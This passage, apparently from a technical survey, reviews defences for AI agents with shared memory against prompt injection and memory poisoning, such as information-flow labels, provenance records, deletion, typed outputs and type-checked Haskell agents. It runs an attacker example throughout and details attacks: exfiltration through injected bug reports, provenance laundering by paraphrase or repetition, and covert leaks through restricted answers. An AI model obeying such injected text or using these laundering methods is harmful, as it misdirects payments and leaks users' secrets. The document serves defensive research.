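That assumption is less safe under attack. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, a coding agent, and pay less attention as prompts accumulate. FLOWSH applies labels to shell commands, which can read and change many files at once. On office-style tasks, it cut approval requests per completed task by a factor of 5.8 compared with a permissive sandbox, but completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. If Alice sees fewer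 requests, she may look more closely at the one about Mallory's account number, but she still can't judge it from the label alone and would need to phone Northgate.

### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Its example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report that tells the agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. FIDES labels the report untrusted and public. If the model obeys and reads the file, the content it reads is labeled private, and FIDES blocks the comment because the commenting tool accepts only public data. FIDES would also block an attempt to overwrite a file, because the tool for writing files doesn't accept untrusted input.

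By default, the framework hides untrusted tool results in variables and gives the agent a quarantined model for reading them. Developers can choose whether a violation stops the call or triggers a request for approval. They can also turn enforcement off, so that labels propagate but nothing is blocked.

Neither the announcement nor the documentation gives a rule for memory that outlasts a run. If a tool has no declared label, its output counts as untrusted according to Microsoft's documentation, but as trusted according to the announcement. Other unlabelled content counts as trusted in the documentation. If a search tool fetches Mallory's note, the documented default hides it, but if a developer's own code adds the same note to the context without a label, it counts as trusted. A company with a shared memory should therefore store a label with each entry and attach it at retrieval, however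 the entry reaches the context. FLOWSH does this for files, and *MemLineage* (2026) does it for memory entries.

The framework's integrity labels have only two values, trusted and untrusted, which is too coarse for a shared memory. Ben's entry may be trustworthy enough for a payment but not for changing the company's password rules. The store can keep each entry's full set of writers and convert it to one of the two values for each request, but once entries have mixed in a conversation, the framework's labels can't be used to identify whose text made the conversation untrusted.

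The announcement and the documentation also differ on how the tool setting that refuses untrusted input works. According to the announcement, it refuses a call if any argument comes from an untrusted source, while the documentation describes a check on what the model has read so far. If the account number for a payment is in a hidden variable, only the check on arguments is certain to stop the payment.

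GitHub's server for connecting agents to its repositories now supplies labels too. According to Microsoft, it marks material from public repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted. This protects a company's agents from strangers, but it treats everything in a private repository as equally reliable, whoever wrote it.

### How quickly labels grow

Hiding content in variables helps only while the planner model doesn't read what they contain. If it has to read the retrieved entries, its context soon becomes untrusted. Suppose a fraction p of the entries in a shared memory are untrusted and the software retrieves ten for each query, each chosen independently. After n queries in one conversation, the probability that the context is still trusted is (1 − p)¹⁰ⁿ.

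| Queries in one conversation | 5% of entries untrusted | 1% of entries untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | 36% | 82% |
| 5 | 8% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 13% |

To have a 90% chance of getting through 20 queries, the company could tolerate only about one untrusted entry in 1,900.

Real searches are not independent. Twenty questions about Northgate will return many of the same entries, so an honest conversation may stay trusted for longer than the table suggests. But an attacker can write entries that match a particular subject, and one such entry may make every conversation about Northgate untrusted.

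If each query started a new conversation, each conversation would have a 60% chance of staying trusted, so about 12 of the 20 could still use the payment tool. Microsoft is considering labels that decay when the software condenses a long conversation, but an untrusted note doesn't become safer with age. Removing the note isn't enough either, because the software would also have to remove any later model replies that repeat it or depend on it.

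Shared memory creates a further problem because the agent writes back to it. Suppose the agent records each task after retrieving ten entries in a fresh conversation. If 5% of the store is untrusted at the start, about 40% of the new records will be untrusted, even if no supplier took part in the tasks. Later searches then retrieve those records, so by the time the store has doubled in size, nearly half of it is untrusted, although no outsider has written anything since the start.

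*APPA* (2026) proves that a running agent's label can only become more restrictive, until further inputs no longer change it. Each label combines a set of readers with a level of trust. For n possible readers and two levels of trust, at most n + 1 inputs can make the label stricter. This bound is not very reassuring, because after the last of those inputs nobody is allowed to read the output and nothing sensitive is allowed to depend on it.

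In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to test how far better design can limit the loss of utility. They varied the number of agents, the connections between them and the mix of agent types. Some designs lost less utility than others, but none could fully prevent the loss. They conclude that such systems also need a way to relax labels deliberately.

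### Dropping inputs that seem to make no difference

Another approach does not assume that every input affected the output. If the agent used only Ben's entry, the label could be {Ben} even though the context also held Mallory's note. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui et al., 2024) proposes a method for this. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the system looks for a subset of the context that produces a response similar to the original. It then regenerates the response from that subset alone and gives it the subset's label. The new response is about as useful and may have a less restrictive label.

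*RTBAS* (Zhong et al., 2025) builds on this by applying the idea to an agent's tool calls. It estimates influence in two ways. One uses the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. The other uses a second language model to judge which inputs mattered.

Both of RTBAS's methods can be wrong. The size of a token's attention weight doesn't prove whether the token changed the output. The judge model has to read the untrusted text to assess it, so Mallory can address an injection to the judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which surveys ways of propagating labels, singles out this selective approach as explicitly giving up soundness for utility.

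Generating the response again seems to avoid these errors, because a model that never receives Mallory's note can't copy from it. But the note can still affect which entries the system keeps. Suppose the memory holds three entries about Northgate's account:

| Entry | Label |
|---|---|
| Northgate's account ends in 41 | {Ben} |
| Correction: Northgate has moved, and its account now ends in 77 | {Ben} |
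| Northgate moved back, so use the account ending in 41 | {Mallory} |

Without Mallory's note, the model follows the correction and answers 77. With the note, it answers 41. The system then looks for a smaller context that gives the same answer and finds that Ben's first entry is enough. It drops the other two, generates 41 again and labels the answer {Ben}. The payment passes the check and goes to an account that Northgate has closed. Mallory's note determined which of Ben's entries the final model call used, even though that call didn't include the note.

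The answer's label must therefore include the selection's label. If the selection rule compares subsets with a response to the full context, it depends on every entry in that context, so the correct label is the full join that the method was meant to avoid. Better estimates of influence would not remove this dependence.

*Sightline* (2026) is a more recent attempt to narrow labels. On an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the labels that the join had carried over from inputs with no real influence. It missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes, close to the researchers' 5% limit. Almost all the attacks in the test kept their labels, and none got past an integrity policy, while three competing methods let some through.

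These results are good, but an error rate measured on test episodes applies only to similar episodes. An attacker who can write to a shared memory every day can look for entries on which the estimate fails. Even without an attacker, a 3.9% error rate gives a 55% chance of missing at least one influence in 20 independent episodes.

Removing half of the unnecessary labels also helps little after many queries. In the earlier example, suppose none of the untrusted entries has any influence, and the system drops each one's label with probability one half. The effective share of untrusted entries falls from 5% to 2.5%. The chance that the context is still trusted after one query rises from 60% to 78%, but the chance after 20 queries rises only from 0.004% to 0.6%.

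Estimates of influence may be more useful for investigating problems than for permitting actions. NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), traces how a source influenced an agent's later behaviour, including across sessions, by looking for similar strings and meanings. Someone auditing a wrong payment could use such a tool to find suspicious entries. If the tool missed one, the audit would be incomplete, but the miss would not let another payment through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with graded ones that express how much information an output carries about each input. A payment policy would then need a threshold, and Mallory's false account number might fall below it because it is only a few digits long.

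Selection is safe if it doesn't depend on untrusted text. The company could decide in advance that any answer used in a payment comes from a model call that receives only entries by Alice and Ben. A separate call could read everything and answer Alice's other questions. Mallory could then tell Alice when a delivery will arrive without affecting where the money goes, unless Alice herself copies something from that answer into a payment request. This requires a second model call, and the payment call can't use anything a supplier reports, even when it is true.

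## Origin-bound memory: keeping labels when entries are summarised or rewritten

FIDES can compute the right label for what a model writes, but in a persistent memory that label must still be attached when other conversations read the text weeks later. Memory systems rarely keep text unchanged. They condense the day's entries, merge duplicates and rephrase notes, usually with a language model, and the new text reads like the agent's own knowledge.

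### Mallory's note after one night

Suppose a nightly job summarises the assistant's new memory entries by subject. On Monday, Mallory mentions the false account in a chat, and Ben notes that Northgate invoices at the end of the month. The job merges the two entries. On Tuesday, Alice asks for Northgate's details, and the assistant saves its answer. The table compares three ways of deciding where each text came from.

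| Text in the store | Label from the login | Source suggested by the wording | Join of the stored labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: "Mallory says Northgate's new account ends in 52" | {Mallory} | A supplier's claim | {Mallory} |
| Monday night: "Northgate: invoices at month end, account ending in 52" | Empty, as nobody is logged in | A company record | {Ben, Mallory} |
| Tuesday: "Northgate's account on file ends in 52" | {Alice} | An established fact | {Alice, Ben, Mallory} |

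After the first nightly job, the login label no longer names Mallory, and the wording no longer indicates a supplier. Only the stored labels still name her. To preserve her name, the software has to combine the labels of everything the job read and save the result where the model can't edit it.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often summaries misstate where their content came from. An agent read outside text in one task, a model condensed it into memory, and a later task tested whether the agent acted on it. In one setting, with summaries by the small model Qwen2.5-3B, 8.3% of attacks led to the harmful action, but 99.0% of the summaries presented the outside text as the user's own history, an established workflow or something already confirmed. Memory can therefore fill with entries that have false origins even when few attacks succeed.

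Text can influence later agents through a summary even when the summary leaves out the suspicious wording. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 pairs of online discussions with GPT-4o-mini. The first agent to reply was hostile in one discussion of each pair and constructive in the other. Later agents saw a running summary and the message they were answering. A classifier scored all text for toxicity from 0 to 1, and every summary fell below the usual cut-off of 0.5. Yet later replies averaged 0.141 in the hostile discussions and 0.001 in the others. The gap was still 0.097 when agents saw only the summary. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was just 0.015 even when agents saw both the summary and the message.

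Rewriting toxic summaries left a gap of 0.086, while redacting toxic messages before summarising reduced it to 0.0004. The second method also cleaned the messages that agents were answering, which may explain part of the difference. Hostility is harder to identify than an account number, but the experiment is still a good reason to label a summary by what the summariser read rather than by which words remain.

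### Three ways to erase an origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways to make an entry look more trustworthy without anyone trusted vouching for it. All of them would work on Mallory's account number:

- The agent paraphrases the note, as the nightly job does, and loses the link to the original.
- The assistant passes the number to a trusted tool, perhaps one that checks the format of account numbers, and the tool returns it in its result.
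- Mallory plants the number in several places, and the agent takes the repetition for agreement.

Louck calls a defence malleable if such steps can raise an entry's authority. Let D be a defence that gives each entry x one of three labels, ordered untrusted ⊏ agent ⊏ trusted. D is malleable if, for some entry x and some sequence τ of these steps,

D(τ(x)) ⊐ D(x).

For labels that are sets of writers, a non-malleable defence may add names when it rewrites an entry but may never remove one.

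Rewriting an entry can change any label that software infers from its text. Links between entries have the same weakness if the software reconstructs them by comparing texts. Louck's design, TMA-NM, instead records the origin when the agent writes the entry, based on the channel the data came through: the user's prompt, an authenticated tool, the agent itself or anything else. A monitor outside the model keeps the record.

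An entry with several sources gets the label of the least trusted one, which is the join rule applied to storage. The monitor can't see inside a tool, so it applies the same rule to the tool's inputs and labels the result untrusted if any argument or retrieved entry is untrusted, even if the company trusts the tool. A sensitive action may use an untrusted value only after the user or two independent trusted sources have confirmed it.

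Like FIDES's default labels, the four origins suit an agent with one user. Louck treats another user's message as untrusted and leaves memory shared between agents out of scope. In a shared store, though, Ben's entry comes from the user when Ben is asking and from another user when Alice is asking, so the monitor would have to record each writer's name instead of one of the four origins.

### The benchmark

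Louck tested five defences on eight models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude Opus 4.1, with tasks such as payments and settings changes in 12 business areas. The middle columns show the share of attacks that led to the harmful action. The last column shows the share of legitimate actions based on unconfirmed outside information that the agent took without asking the user.

| Defence | Entry as planted | After one of the three steps | Unconfirmed actions that ran |
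|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Links to source entries | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Labels within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All five allowed every legitimate action that had confirmation. The fourth row represents systems such as FIDES, but Louck's version assumes that memory is clean, so retrieved text arrives without a label. The row is therefore not evidence against a version of FIDES that stores labels with entries.

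TMA-NM's attack success rates of zero follow from its rule if the origin labels are correct, and in this benchmark the monitor assigned those labels. A test with Mem0, a memory framework whose model rewrites what it stores, is more informative. Attacks succeeded in 50.0% of episodes without the defence and in none with it, and both versions carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions. The labels survived Mem0's rewriting because the monitor kept them in a separate record.

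Tuning the other defences didn't stop all the attacks. When the link-based defence refused every unclear case, the success rate of paraphrase attacks fell from 78% to zero, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still worked. That setting also blocked all legitimate actions with unclear sources. A judge model set to allow every legitimate action let through 25.9% of attacks.

TMA-NM guards only actions, so the assistant's answers to Alice may still be wrong.

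### What the model checking proves

Louck also modelled the design in TLA+, a language for specifying systems as states and steps, and used the program TLC to check every state the model can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming sources. It contains no language model, and it represents paraphrasing as a step that changes an entry's text and links but not its recorded origin.

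The model checker TLC found that an attacker could get past a gate that decides from text or links by writing an untrusted entry, paraphrasing it and acting on it. It also found a violation when Louck switched off the recording of origins. With TMA-NM's rule, no untrusted entry triggered a sensitive action without confirmation in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

A model with three slots is very small, so Louck also checked an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. TLC started from every state of the small model that satisfies the condition, including unreachable ones, and confirmed that no single step breaks it. Louck then argues by hand, without a machine-checked proof, that the steps don't depend on the number of slots or sessions, so the condition should hold for a store of any size.

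The proof assumes that origin labels are correct. Its inductive argument covers writing, paraphrasing, confirming and acting, but not combining several entries into one. A nightly merge is therefore safe only if the software computes the join of their labels correctly every time, which the proof doesn't show.

Louck's theorem that any gate deciding from text or links can be fooled is also too strong as worded, because a gate that refuses every action can't be fooled. The difficulty is accepting honest entries while refusing laundered ones that read the same.

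### Permissions after a conversation is condensed

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove exactly how hard that is. Consider a system that sees text but no record of who wrote it. Let P_L be the distribution of everything it reads when a legitimate source wrote a certain record, and P_A the distribution when an attacker did. If p_L and p_A are the probabilities that the system accepts the record's account number in each case, then

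p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If Mallory writes exactly as an honest supplier would, the distance is zero, and a system that accepts 95% of honest notices will accept 95% of Mallory's, whatever model or prompt it uses.

Fei and colleagues studied compaction, in which coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have a model summarise the earlier turns when a conversation nears the context limit. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded, the software inserted the summary as a user message. Progent, a defence that derives an agent's permissions from the user's request, then treats the summary as the user's own words.

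In one test, the user gave a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, which came from an attacker, stated a different account number as plain data. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when GPT-4o wrote the policy and 59% when GPT-5.5 did. Permissions derived from the user's own messages never allowed this. In a related test, the models that wrote the summaries flagged injected instructions in 219 of 220 cases but left most plain data unmarked.

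Fei and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent read the summary but give the permission system only the user's original messages. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each message on arrival, copies the messages word for word during compaction, and checks that the list is complete and in order. If the check fails, the agent gets no permissions.

Completeness matters because an attacker can mislead by leaving things out. If Alice orders a payment and then cancels it, an attacker can drop the cancellation, and the remaining text will still be hers and have a correct origin label.

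The table gives results for 40 AgentDojo episodes under attack, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Source of the permissions | What the agent reads | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest request only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| Tagged messages | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| Tagged messages | The user's messages only | 1 | 26 |
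| Original request, no compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

The tags had almost no effect on utility. When the summary was given as a tool result, the agent completed 19 tasks with tags and 18 without. The drop from 27 comes mostly from working with a summary.

Fei and colleagues studied single sessions and left memory across sessions to later work. Their method also can't supply a value the user never gave. If Alice only says "pay Northgate", her messages contain no account number, so the company has to authenticate whatever source provides one.

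### One label per store, entry or claim

The nightly summary contains a harmless remark by Ben and a dangerous number from Mallory. How much of the summary the company can still use depends on what the labels attach to:

| One label for each | Ben's remark on invoices | Mallory's account number | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | Everyone who ever wrote to it | The same | Blocks nearly every sensitive action |
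| Entry | {Ben}, then {Ben, Mallory} after the merge | {Mallory}, then {Ben, Mallory} | Each merge spreads names to more text |
| Claim | {Ben} | {Mallory} | Something has to match claims to sources |

Xu and colleagues chose claims. Their defence, PPMF, which they describe as a firewall for memory, follows a non-amplification rule: a summary may preserve information but may not raise its authority. If q is a claim in an entry, such as an account number, and supp(q) is the set of observations that support it, then

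auth(q) ≤ min {auth(o) : o ∈ supp(q)}.

The exception is a confirmation by the user, which the platform records for one person, one target and one kind of action, so Mallory couldn't confirm a payment on Alice's behalf. To find a claim's support, the software follows stored references to memory entries. If there are no references, it compares the tool call's arguments, such as account numbers and web addresses, with the entries' metadata. When several entries match, it uses the least trusted one. Purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects need confirmed support.

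One test used 30 attacks, 12 legitimate actions and summaries written by Qwen2.5-14B. Without a defence, 93.3% of the attacks succeeded. A content filter lowered this to 20.0% but blocked half the legitimate actions. PPMF stopped all the attacks and allowed all the legitimate actions. Asking the summariser to mention sources in its text did not work on its own, as 96.7% of attacks succeeded with Qwen2.5-3B.

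Every legitimate action in the test came with a recorded confirmation, so the perfect score doesn't show how often ordinary work would have to stop for confirmation. PPMF also depends on complete and genuine records. When 20% of the provenance fields were missing, PPMF still blocked every attack but completed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. When 10% of confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Xu and colleagues did not test memory that several customers share.

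Matching an account number to an entry shows where the number appears, but not why the model chose it. In the FIDES discussion, Mallory's note led the model to choose an outdated account number from one of Ben's entries, so matching the number would identify only Ben and miss Mallory's influence.

Zou and colleagues propose a more elaborate way of labelling claims for AgentKernel. The software divides a conversation into segments with known sources, extracts possible memory items and determines which segments support each one. It then looks for the least restrictive label under which the item remains valid. A session might contain a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and a web excerpt (untrusted and public). A single label for the whole session would be untrusted and secret, but with separate labels the preference can stay trusted and public.

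Zou and colleagues concede that hostile text can blur the boundaries between segments and so be given a more trusted label than it should. For example, Mallory might write "Ben in purchasing has confirmed the new account", hoping that the software attributes the claim to Ben. Using one label for each session avoids this risk.

The company can avoid that risk by using separate model calls, as it could for payments. One nightly call would summarise the entries by Alice and Ben, and another would summarise the suppliers' entries. No summary could then connect a supplier's delivery date with Ben's order, so the assistant would have to connect them when someone asked.

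### Withdrawing a poisoned entry

Suppose Alice phones Northgate and learns that the account is false. Deleting Mallory's note would still leave the account number in the nightly summary and in the answer the assistant saved on Tuesday. According to Ding and colleagues, copies may also survive in logs, embeddings, cached prompts and learned procedures.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) defines complete deletion of a message m as removing everything in Dep(m). This set contains m, every message that a model wrote with m in its context, every message written with one of those in its context, and so on. Current products don't delete this completely. In one demonstration, a user removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked it to forget the fact, but Copilot mentioned it again because the chat history still held it.

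Finding Dep(m) requires both labels and links between entries. Mallory's name in a label shows that she influenced an entry, but not which of her notes influenced it. Without links, the company would have to withdraw everything she influenced, including her correct delivery dates.

The strict rule can remove a lot, because if every conversation begins with a running summary, everything the agent writes afterwards depends on everything in that summary. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, limits this by giving the model at most five relevant past messages. The rule also creates a new attack on a shared store. If Mallory may have her own remarks deleted, she can also get her colleagues' entries deleted, as long as the agent wrote them with one of her remarks in context.

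Rebuilding entries avoids some of this loss. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that withdraws every affected entry, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources. The system returns an entry to use only after the entry has passed tests and everything it depends on has been rebuilt. Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of affected entries in use after a source was deleted or corrected, or became outdated. MemoRepair left none when its links were complete. But after deletions, it restored only 22.4% of potentially repairable entries on one benchmark and 5.1% on another, where many entries needed the deleted source. When 1% of the links were missing, 17.7% of affected entries stayed in use, because one missing link can hide a chain of later entries.

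Ding and colleagues point out that many systems have already lost these links by the time someone asks for a deletion, because their summaries don't record their sources. Searching for the information to be deleted is a poor substitute for those links. *MemCut* (2026) tested which facts could still be recovered after a clean-up. In 12 of 16 configurations, the most recoverable facts were those that follow from a chain of relations. The evidence for these facts names the right people and firms but doesn't share the wording of the deletion request.

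Counting an entry's remaining sources is also not enough. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) uses such counts to separate entries that depend only on deleted memories from entries that have other support. It marks the supported entries as outdated or keeps them with a lower count. After Mallory's note was deleted, the nightly summary would still have Ben as a source, but its text would also still contain Mallory's account number. The company has to regenerate the text from Ben's entry, then recompute the label from the sources actually used.

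Mallory's note may also have caused the nightly job to discard something, such as Northgate's real account number, which would have looked out of date. Restoring it requires old versions. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that keeps every revision and marks the current one with a movable tag. If Mallory's note stopped the assistant from writing an entry at all, that entry has no old version and no links. To recover it, the company would have to keep the original records and rerun the nightly jobs without the note.

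## Type systems: limiting what a value can say and what a program can do

A label records who influenced an entry but doesn't change what the entry contains. If the planner model reads Mallory's note, it reads the whole note, and Alice's conversation loses the payment tool. Type systems from programming languages offer two further controls. One restricts the values that may pass from untrusted text to the planner model, so that they can't contain an instruction. The other restricts the programs an agent may run.

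A type describes which values an expression in a program can have, such as whole numbers, text or lists of dates, and what the program may do with them. A type checker works out the type of each expression and rejects the program if any of them conflict. If a payment function needs a number for the amount and a program passes it the text "next Thursday", the checker reports an error before the program runs. The check doesn't depend on particular inputs, so a program that passes has no such errors on any input.

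### Answers with no room for an instruction

FIDES normally hides a quarantined model's answers from the planner model, but some plans depend on them. An agent that may not read a bug report, for example, can only guess which of several thousand files contains the bug. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the planner model read the answer as long as it has one of four types:

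- integers
- floating-point numbers, which can have decimals
- booleans, which are either true or false
- enums, which are choices from a fixed list that the developer has checked in advance

An answer may combine several such values, including lists up to a small maximum length, and most model providers' structured-output features enforce the format. Free text can go only into a hidden variable, as in FIDES. The FIDES paper had also suggested letting the planner model read booleans and enums.

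Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way. The first shops online and judges products partly by their reviews, any of which may contain an injection. The quarantined model turns each review into two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The planner model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews.

The second agent arranges meetings by email, and its quarantined model reduces the other person's messages to a list of time slots. The third agent fixes bugs. Its quarantined model reads the bug report and returns a bug category, the expected size of the fix and a list of suspicious code regions. Each region consists of a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as a test that probably covers the bug. Another model that hasn't read the report uses this information to write three repair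 plans. A judge that has read the report then picks one, but can return only its number.

The table compares each agent without and with the restriction.

| Agent and model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling, GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of natural-language context in real bug reports. The shopping result is weak evidence that other tasks lose no performance, because an agent could do well on that benchmark while ignoring the reviews. WebShop, the simulated store, has no reviews of its own, so GPT-4o wrote them, and the benchmark scores a purchase on the attributes and price the user asked for.

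A shared memory of order numbers and delivery dates would probably lose little of its value under such a scheme, but one that holds advice on handling a difficult supplier would lose most of it.

### Three bits, a hundred times over

Suppose the company's assistant stores each supplier's message as one of eight categories, such as "delivery delayed" or "invoice disputed". A value that can take N forms carries at most log₂ N bits, so each category carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) likewise calculates the capacity of a typed boundary around a language model as the logarithm of the number of outputs it can produce, provided the input fully determines the output.

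Let X be Mallory's message, V the stored category and Y anything the assistant later does for Alice. If the message can affect Y only through V, then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; V) ≤ log₂ 8 = 3 bits,

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity carries about another. The first inequality is a standard result of information theory: processing a value can't add information about where it came from. However many summaries and searches lie between V and Y, Mallory's wording can't get through.

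But the limit applies to each value separately. If Mallory sends 100 messages, their categories can form 8¹⁰⁰ = 2³⁰⁰ different sequences, so the messages can carry up to 300 bits. That is enough for a short instruction of 60 characters, using a 32-symbol alphabet at 5 bits per character. An eight-digit account number takes only nine messages, because there are 100 million such numbers and nine categories can form about 134 million sequences (8⁹).

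A planner model wouldn't normally read a row of categories as a sentence, so the 300 bits are an upper limit on Mallory's influence, not an estimate of the likely harm. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent an attacker from encoding text in them. The cap works within one answer, but a shared memory collects answers for months. The company could keep only the latest category for each supplier, so that a search returns at most 3 bits from Mallory. Notes the assistant wrote after earlier searches could still preserve older categories, and Mallory can also convey information by choosing when or whether to write.

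Integers need a size limit because the type-directed design allows any integer, and one with 91 digits carries more than 300 bits. The argument that an integer can't hold a command therefore depends on how models read numbers. The bug-fixing agent's answers also carry more information than they appear to. In a repository with 2,048 files of 1,024 lines each, the file number carries 11 bits, each of the two line numbers carries up to 10, and the role carries 3, for a total of up to 34 bits per region.

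### A false value of the right type

An answer restricted to a few bits can still do harm. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models the worst case for a quarantined model, in which an injection can only corrupt the model's answer, but the attacker chooses what that answer is. The format limits which answers the attacker can choose but doesn't make the chosen answer true.

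If the format asks for an account number as an integer, Mallory's passes. How much she can do depends on the type that the company chooses:

| Type of the account number | Possible values | Capacity | What Mallory can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Give the planner model instructions |
| Eight-digit integer | 100,000,000 | 26.6 bits | Send the payment to any account |
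| Enum of accounts held by 64 registered suppliers | 64 | 6 bits | Send the payment to her own registered account |
| Enum of accounts verified for Northgate, of which there is one | 1 | 0 bits | Nothing |

The third row is unsafe even though the company has checked every account on the list, because Mallory is also a supplier and her account is on it. The last row is safe, and the company no longer needs her note to make the payment.

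Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception, which they treat as separate from prompt injection. But they overstate how well the bug-fixing agent's repair plans are protected, describing them as beyond the reach of an injection because the model that writes them never reads the bug report. The plans depend on the list of code regions, which an attacker can influence. A false report could point the agent to a working security check and categorise it as faulty logic. The agent may then "repair" the check without receiving any instruction from the attacker.

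The medians in the shopping agent offer some protection against this, because one hostile review among ten can barely move a median. An attacker would have to write about half the reviews to control it. In a shared memory, a similar rule would have to count people rather than entries, since Mallory can write as many entries as she likes.

Restricted answers can also leak secrets. Jacob and colleagues place no limits on what the planner model may send to the quarantined model. In Dongol's analysis, the attacker's answer may depend on everything in the question. Suppose the assistant tells the quarantined model Alice's maximum price and asks which delivery slot in Mallory's offer is best. An injection in the offer could make the model pick a slot that encodes the price, and the assistant would then send that slot to Mallory. With eight slots, she could learn which of eight price bands contains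 Alice's maximum. To prevent this, the assistant should leave the price out of the question.

Restricted types therefore don't replace labels. A stored category that came from Mallory's message still needs the label {Mallory}. Without it, "invoice disputed" will look like the company's own record a month later.

### Programs that must pass a type checker

The second use of types leaves text unchanged and restricts what the agent can do with it. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, the model acts by writing Haskell programs. Each request specifies the type that the model's program must have. If the program has a type error, the model gets the error message and tries again. The program runs only after it passes the type check.

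This provides security because Haskell is a pure language, in which an expression's type shows whether running it can have outside effects, such as writing a file or sending a message. Suppose a public website offers an AI calculator and requires every answer to have the type of a plain integer. A visitor asks it to delete the server's files and then compute a factorial. Even if the model writes such a program, the deletion command gives the whole program a different type, and the type checker rejects it. Safe Haskell, a restricted version of the language, removes the features that would let a program hide an effect.

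Types can also guarantee where a value came from. In the paper's main example, an agent compiles a bibliography and may save only records that it fetched from a trusted database. The save function accepts only records of type `Trusted Bib`, and only the function that fetches from the database can produce that type. The model can sort and filter these records, but it can't create one from its own text. In 100 tests with Claude Sonnet 5, none of this agent's 925 citations were false, compared with 19 of 1,002 for an agent with an ordinary web search tool. The records could still be unsuitable for the topic, since the type guarantees only their source.

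For information flow, the system uses LIO, an existing Haskell library. LIO keeps a current label for the running program, much as FIDES does for a conversation. Once a program for Alice has read Mallory's note, a payment function that allows only {Alice, Ben} will refuse to run. To avoid this, the program can use `toLabeled`, which runs part of the program separately, lets only that part's label rise, and returns the result in a sealed wrapper of type `Labeled`. The main program can pass the wrapper around without changing its own label, but opening the wrapper raises that label.

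This resembles the hidden variables in FIDES, except that the separate part may contain another agent with tools. That agent could fetch an email and draft a reply, while LIO checks each action against the agent's own raised label. An agent can also start other agents, but it can't give them wider permissions than its own.

The developer still has to decide which arguments may arrive sealed. One function in the paper sends a message, taking the recipient as an ordinary value and a body that may be sealed. It checks that nothing untrusted has influenced the program's choice of recipient, then opens the body and sends it. A similar payment function must take the account number as an ordinary value and apply the same check to it. If it accepted a sealed account number and opened it, the payment would go to Mallory's account.

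A revised version of the paper proves that the language's guarantees still hold after adding a model that writes code. The proof treats the model as a function that may return any program, and limits how deeply agents can call other agents. It replaces each call to an agent with ordinary code that gets a program from the model, checks its type and runs it. Induction on the depth of the calls shows that the new program makes the same tool calls as the old one. Since the new program is ordinary code, any property that the type system guarantees for ordinary code holds for both. The proof doesn't model the randomness in a language model's output, so it doesn't establish the equality of probabilities that noninterference between users requires.

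### What the policies cost in Haskell

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, called the system TypeGuard and tested it with GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. TypeGuard completed 15 tasks without information-flow policies and 8 with them, and it resisted all 105 injection attempts under each of two kinds of attack. The revision renames the system ELBA and tests four models. All four resisted every injection in the standard tests even with the policies switched off, so their perfect scores are not evidence that the policies work.

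The revision adds a harder adversarial test with 735 attempts per model, in which the policies did make a difference. The table gives results without and with policies.

| Model | Slack tasks completed, out of 21, with no attack | Injections resisted in the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 → 10 | 57.8% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 → 9 | 62.6% → 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 → 10 | 84.5% → 100% |
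| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 → 8 | 73.5% → 100% |
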